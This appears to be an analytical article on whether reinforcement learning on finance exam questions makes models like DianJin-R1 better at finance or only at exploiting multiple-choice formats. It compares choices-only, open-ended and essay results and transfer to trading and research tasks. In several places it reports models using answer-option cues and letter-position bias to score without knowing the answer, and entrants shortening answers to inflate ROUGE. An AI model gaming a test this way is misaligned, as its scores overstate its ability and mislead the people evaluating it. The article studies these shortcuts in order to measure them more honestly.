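One of their examples resembles CFLUE's copyright question, in which the correct option stands out from the rest. The question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

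Choices-only tests miss elimination that depends on the question. The bond question's original options, 97.33, 100.00 and 102.78, suggest that the answer is a bond price, but they don't show whether the yield is above or below the coupon, so a model that sees only the options has to guess. Once it sees the question, it can eliminate both wrong options without calculating the price, because a bond whose yield is above its coupon is priced below 100. A choices-only score near chance therefore does not rule out shortcuts.

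### The same question with and without options

Comparing scores with and without options can detect both kinds of shortcut. Raman and colleagues measure the difference after allowing for lucky guesses. If a model scores *a* without options and *b* with *n* options, they define exploitation as

$$E = \left(b - \frac{1}{n}\right) - a\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*E* is the score with options minus the score that the guessing formula predicts. A model that scores 60% without options should reach 70% with four options if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it scores 92%, *E* is 22 points. This method measures what the model can do without options, whereas the correction for guessing infers it from wrong answers.

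Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason over the options, well above the gain expected from guessing. Reasoning models usually exploited the options more than other models did. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, which left less room for improvement.

A model that calculates a slightly wrong result can still get the question right by choosing the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Part of the gap may also come from the grading, because a fixed program marked the open-ended answers and could have rejected some correct ones written in an unexpected form.

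Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to open-ended performance when models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose a letter without further reasoning. An exam benchmark could use this procedure without rewriting its questions if each question makes sense without its options. It works less well for models that cannot switch off their reasoning, because they can start eliminating options as soon as they see them.

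Harder distractors did not stop models from guessing. Without seeing the questions, reasoning models beat chance by a wider margin on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than other models did on MMLU, which has four. Guo and colleagues used improved distractors in training, which reduced rewards for flawed reasoning, but a model might still find other patterns in those distractors.

Neither Raman and colleagues nor Balepur and colleagues tested a professional finance exam. Raman and colleagues came closest with STEER-ME, a microeconomics benchmark. Its answers are numbers or formulas, so it resembles the quantitative part of the CFA exams more than it resembles questions about rules, ethics or suitability.

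CFA studies report scores in both formats, but for different questions. In the Level III tests by Patel and colleagues, each format had its own questions and marking method, so the scores do not show how much the answer options affected the results. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) also covers both formats at Level III. One of its multiple-choice prompts tells the model to consider why each option could be right or wrong, which encourages elimination.

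### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a finance model before and after reinforcement learning on exam questions, with the same questions in all three formats. Such an experiment could separate the main explanations for a higher exam score:

| What training improved | With options | Without options | Options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | Higher | Higher | Little change |
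| Elimination that uses the question | Higher | Little change | Little change |
| Use of cues in the options | Higher | Little change | Higher |

The closest existing experiment is a small one by Balepur and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct either to give the correct answer directly or, with GRPO, to reason first. GRPO outperformed direct training mainly when the model could see the question, and had little advantage when it saw only the options. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment compared two training methods on general questions, not a finance model before and after training on exam rewards.

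For DianJin-R1, the "before" model should be the version after supervised training but before reinforcement learning. Both versions need the same prompts, response length limit and scoring script. The test questions should also be new to the model, because remembering an answer would raise its score on questions shown without options, just as knowledge would.

The experiment would not need a very large question bank. The 7B version of DianJin-R1 gained 4.84 points on CFLUE during reinforcement learning. If all the questions had four options and the whole gain came from knowledge, the guessing formula predicts that its score without options would rise by about 6.5 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that change would be about four points, small enough to distinguish the rise from no change.

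A higher score when the model sees only the options would need closer study, since a model that knows more finance may also be better at spotting true statements or inferring the question. Researchers could read a sample of the explanations, as Balepur and colleagues did, and replace options that stand out. They could also add a version with a "none of the above" option that is correct only a quarter of the time, to check whether training made the model better at rejecting wrong options or just more likely to choose "none of the above".

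## Other exams, written answers and financial tasks

If training on exam questions teaches a model finance, the benefit should also appear on other exams, in written answers on the same subjects and in financial work. A gain on a task without answer options is hard to explain by guessing. The lack of a gain is much weaker evidence, because the other task may require skills that exams don't train, or the marking script may fail to read the model's answers.

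### DianJin-R1 on other question banks

When the DianJin team tested its 7B model, reinforcement learning brought no clear gain outside CFLUE, the question bank that supplied the training questions. The widest comparison for the 32B model comes from a competitor, Baidu, where Pang and colleagues tested it and its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, when they evaluated FEVO. The changes below combine the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning. The margins of error are calculated as before.

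| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DianJin-R1-32B | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFLUE | 3,864 | 77.95% | 86.75% | +8.80 | ±1.7 |
| FinanceIQ | 7,173 | 77.67% | 62.40% | −15.27 | ±1.5 |
| Fin-Eva | 3,584 | 74.70% | 76.00% | +1.30 | ±2.0 |
| Fin CPA | 215 | 51.20% | 60.80% | +9.60 | ±9.3 |
| Fin CCR | 602 | 77.24% | 85.38% | +8.14 | ±4.4 |
| OpenFinData | 650 | 80.00% | 85.85% | +5.85 | ±4.1 |
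| MATH-500 | 500 | 81.00% | 88.20% | +7.20 | ±4.5 |

DianJin-R1-32B answered about 1,100 fewer FinanceIQ questions correctly than the model it came from. Learned habits that help only on CFLUE would make this drop hard to explain, because FinanceIQ is also a bank of Chinese certification questions, and the model improved on calculation and mathematics tests that resemble CFLUE much less.

The marking script may instead have missed many answers. Pang and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeated themselves and never answered when the program always picked the most likely next token, so they added some randomness for those models. They list DianJin-R1 in a separate group of specialist models, so it is unclear whether they added randomness for it too, although a bad setting should have hurt the other scores as well. DianJin-R1 was also trained on many questions with several correct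 options. If it sometimes gives two letters where FinanceIQ accepts only one, it would lose marks. *RealFin* reports that some models list several or all of the options when they are uncertain.

Baidu's FinanceIQ figures may also contain copying errors, because two pairs of models have identical scores on a test with thousands of questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a newer Qwen3 model both have 77.67%. DeepSeek-R1 and the base version of Qwen2.5-32B both have 78.23%, although the base model scores only 20% on Fin CPA.

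Zheng and colleagues, at Ant Group, report 81.49% for DianJin-R1-32B on FinanceIQ, 19 points more than Baidu reported. Ant is a competitor too, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the model's score. A script that missed 23% of the responses would lower a score of 81% to 62%, but it is hard to see how a faulty set-up could raise a score by that much. The higher figure is therefore probably the better guide to the model's ability, and narrow learning seems the least likely explanation.

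Ant's figure is 3.8 points above Baidu's score for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but this doesn't establish a gain, because the two companies' scores for DianJin-R1-32B on MATH-500 also differ by 3.8 points, and there Baidu's is higher. The model's scores on Chinese accountancy questions vary far more, from 60.8% on Baidu's Fin CPA to 13.8% on the complete questions in *RealFin*. To find out whether there was a gain, someone would have to run both models on FinanceIQ with the same prompt and read the responses that the script rejected.

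### An exam competition in four languages

FinMMEval, a 2026 competition, offers a more neutral setting. *The CLEF-2026 FinMMEval Lab* (Xie, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) describes its exam task, in which every question has four options and one correct answer. The questions include the CFA-style and Chinese accountancy questions from *RealFin* and others from Indian and Arabic exams.

*Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 200 questions in each of four languages. The best scores were 97.5% in English and Arabic and 92.0% in Hindi. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026) gives the best Chinese score as 96.5%. It also describes the DS@GT team's entry, which combined document retrieval with direct scoring of the options and came ninth in both English (69.5%) and Chinese (64.5%).

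If the two sets of questions are equally hard, DianJin-R1-32B's 73.0% on the complete English questions in *RealFin* would fall between eighth and ninth place in the English ranking. But the ranking compares teams' whole systems, not a model before and after exam training, so it can't be used to measure the effect of that training.

One team at the bottom of the ranking scored 9.5% in Arabic, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Many of its answers were probably lost or misread, the same kind of technical failure suspected on FinanceIQ.

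### Essays at CFA Level III

*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* compares 23 models on multiple-choice and essay questions from the same syllabus. Its mock exam has 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions, and the essay questions are worth 149 points in total. GPT-4.1 graded the essays against reference answers and a marking scheme, and a certified human grader marked the same essays.

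The table shows some of the results. The multiple-choice figure is each model's best score across several prompting methods. For the essays, each model wrote three answers and submitted the one it rated highest.

| Model | Multiple-choice | Essays, graded by GPT-4.1 | Essays, graded by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 75.0% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 71.8% | 73.8% |
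| Claude Opus 4 | 73.3% | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 68.3% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only three more multiple-choice questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1, but the human grader scored its essays almost 21 points higher. Palmyra-Fin, a model specialised in finance, answered five fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored more than 27 points lower on the essays. Newer models show a similar pattern. In Patel and colleagues' Level III tests, GPT-5 scored about five points lower than Gemini 3.0 Pro on multiple-choice questions and 20 points lower on written ones.

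The multiple-choice scores are close partly because the test is short. With 60 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Guessing also narrows the differences. Across all 23 models, the human grader scored reasoning models 13.5 points higher than the others on the essays. If the multiple-choice questions have three options, as CFA questions normally do, guessing would shrink a 13.5-point difference in knowledge to nine points. The actual difference on those questions was 3.7 points, so something else must also have contributed. For example, the essays may test skills that the multiple-choice questions don't.

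The human grader gave 5.6 points more than GPT-4.1 on average. The two gave identical marks on about 70% of the answers but disagreed about which model was best. The gap was largest for GPT-4.1's own essays, which it graded at 54.4% and the human grader at 68.5%, so GPT-4.1 didn't favour its own writing. The researchers suggest that their instruction to grade strictly and the short reference answers made GPT-4.1 grade more harshly.

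Self-Discover, a prompting method that asks a model to plan its reasoning before answering, raised the average multiple-choice score from 61.8% to 68.6% compared with a plain prompt, but lowered the average essay score from 57.4% to 46.3%. The multiple-choice version of the prompt includes elimination among its suggested methods. The essay version was different, and elaborate planning may not suit a marking scheme that requires precise answers. Even so, the results show that a method can raise multiple-choice scores without improving written answers.

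All these comparisons are between models or prompts, not between one model before and after reinforcement learning on exam questions.

Written tests can also reward test-taking skills. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 256 short-answer questions about companies' financial statements and news. The test ranks systems by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "Revenue rose 12% because of higher prices", an answer that replaces "rose" with "fell" is wrong but scores 86%, because six of its seven words match. Some entrants shortened their answers, which can raise the score without improving the content.

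### Trading as a multiple-choice task

Trading is much less like an exam, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, Pan and Liew (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about trading and then had it manage a simulated portfolio. Their study tests whether skill on multiple-choice questions carries over to trading. It doesn't test the effect of rewarding correct letters, because they used supervised training on worked solutions rather than reinforcement learning.

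GPT-4o wrote 1,400 questions, 1,000 of them from textbooks and 400 from about 15 years of data on S&P 500 companies. Three other models checked the answers, and experts reviewed the 103 questions on which the three did not agree. The correct answer was A or B in 76.9% of the questions and D in 4.2%, so a model could score well by favouring A and B.

To remove this shortcut from training, Pan and Liew arranged the answer options for each of the 980 training questions in all 24 possible orders. They also varied numerical settings, such as the number of days in a technical indicator, so that the model could not link an answer to a familiar number. This produced about 27,800 examples. Each worked solution described the market, set out the goal and constraints, explained why the other options were worse and ended with a trading plan.

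In the simulation, the model traded in 25-day episodes, starting each with $10,000. Every day it chose one of nine positions: neutral, or a bet on rising or falling prices with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the exposure allowed. The maximum exposure was 2.5 times its capital, and trading was free. Pan and Liew ran 50 episodes each in rising, falling and mixed markets.

The simulation is therefore multiple-choice too, but it has no answer key. Random choices would earn roughly nothing on average, because bets on rising and falling prices would cancel out. A model with a fixed habit can still make money, since always betting on rising prices does well whenever the market rises.

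The table gives accuracy on 210 test questions and average returns per episode. In the third row, "shortcut protection" means reordering the options and varying the numbers.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Test questions | Average return | Rising markets | Falling markets | Mixed markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 6.23% | 24.61% | −4.93% | −0.99% |
| Trained on unchecked questions without worked reasoning | 71.0% | 1.36% | 27.57% | −14.25% | 0.19% |
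| Trained with checks and reasoning, but no shortcut protection | 76.7% | 3.07% | 22.39% | −13.39% | 0.22% |
| Full method | 82.4% | 7.64% | 43.66% | −21.67% | 0.93% |

The full method raised accuracy on the test questions by 25 points but the average return by only 1.4 points. The margin of error on the increase in return is about three points, by a rough estimate from the reported worst-case returns. Pan and Liew stress that accuracy and returns rose together across their three trained versions, but the untrained model had the lowest accuracy of the four and the second-highest return. The simplest form of training raised accuracy by 13 points and cut the return from 6.2% to 1.4%.

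The full method's returns seem to come largely from bigger bets on rising prices. Its average exposure rose from 1.11 times its capital before training to 1.70, close to the maximum of 2.0 that the nine options allow. It gained much more in rising markets and lost more than four times as much in falling ones. But training also made the model steadier, since it changed its positions less than a third as much as before. In mixed markets, its worst episodes lost 2.6% on average, compared with 14.7% before.

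A portfolio that held the same exposure throughout would be a useful control, but the published results don't include one. Pan and Liew trained another version of the model on the reordered questions without the worked reasoning. It chose the same position in every episode, so its returns could have served as a rough substitute, but the paper doesn't report them.

That version also kept choosing the same letter on the test questions, yet it scored 46.2%. Always choosing one letter would score about 25% if the correct answers were evenly spread. Pan and Liew did not reorder the options in the test questions, so favouring certain letters evidently still raised the score. Reordering options during training therefore isn't enough to make the final score measure only knowledge unless the test options are reordered too. The gain from the shortcut protection, 12 more correct answers out of 210,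 is also within sampling error.

Another weakness of the simulation is that its training scenarios and trading episodes both come from past market data, so the models may already have seen some of the periods in which they traded. FinMMEval's trading task avoids this by running live. According to Xie, Elbadry and colleagues, systems must decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell Bitcoin and Tesla shares, and give a short reason. But with only two assets and a limited period, luck could decide much of the ranking.

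### Financial research and assistant tasks

Finance models can differ much less on exams than on other tasks. Zheng and colleagues compared DianJin-R1-32B with Ant's Agentar-Fin-R1-32B on two exam benchmarks and on Finova, the benchmark of financial-assistant tasks. Ant's model led by 7.3 points on FinEval (87.7% to 80.4%) and 5.3 on FinanceIQ, but by 13.9 on Finova (69.9% to 56.0%). Ant also created Finova, which may have favoured its model. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, reinforcement learning on short answers raised one model's FinEval score but halved its Finova score.

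*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which is not by the DianJin team, tested 19 models on 4,800 Chinese tasks based on financial research. In some tasks, the model has to find and correct planted errors in long texts. In others, it has to check claims, calculate indicators or apply rules using a database of Chinese stocks. In the rest, it writes an analysis of an event, and two language models grade the analysis on 12 criteria.

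| Model | Error correction | Database tasks | Written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0 | 39.1 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 63.2 | 57.9 |
| Fin-R1 | 22.8 | 48.2 | 73.7 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 20.7 | 30.9 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 |

Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B, both trained partly on exam questions, did much worse than Qwen3-8B on error correction and database tasks. On written analysis, they beat it by 13 to 16 points and also beat the far larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 67.6. Guessing can't explain that result, but writing style might, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers and was one of the two graders, and both finance models had learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found that the graders slightly favoured certain model families.

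*FinReasoning* concludes that finance models lag behind others of similar size in all three areas. But the gaps it reports match those between the average for the three finance models and the average for all 19 models, regardless of size. One of the three finance models, TouchstoneGPT, scored only 33.0 on written analysis, which lowered the finance average.

Much of the weakness on database tasks comes from unusable output. On the hardest tasks, which require applying rules, DianJin-R1-7B produced a usable response only 16.0% of the time and Fin-R1 59.8%, while GPT-5 always did. The benchmark multiplies this rate by the average quality of the usable responses. The quality score also counts whether the model retrieved the right data, so a lucky final answer earns only partial credit. Fin-R1's usable responses averaged about 65, close to GPT-5's 68.5, while DianJin-R1-7B's averaged 43. Fin-R1's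 low total therefore reflects its formatting more than its reasoning, although the usable responses may have come from easier questions.

DianJin-R1-7B scored higher than Fin-R1 on the CFLUE exam questions (80.3% in its developers' tests, against 68.5% for Fin-R1 in Baidu's), but Fin-R1 did better in all three areas of financial research. DianJin-R1 had an advantage on CFLUE, which supplied its training questions. Fin-R1's training data covered a wider range of tasks, including calculations from company reports, which may have helped it outside exams.

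The benchmark can't show how exam training changed either model, because it doesn't include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model DianJin-R1-7B started from. Qwen3-8B belongs to a newer generation, and its lead on error correction and database tasks may have existed before the finance models had any extra training.
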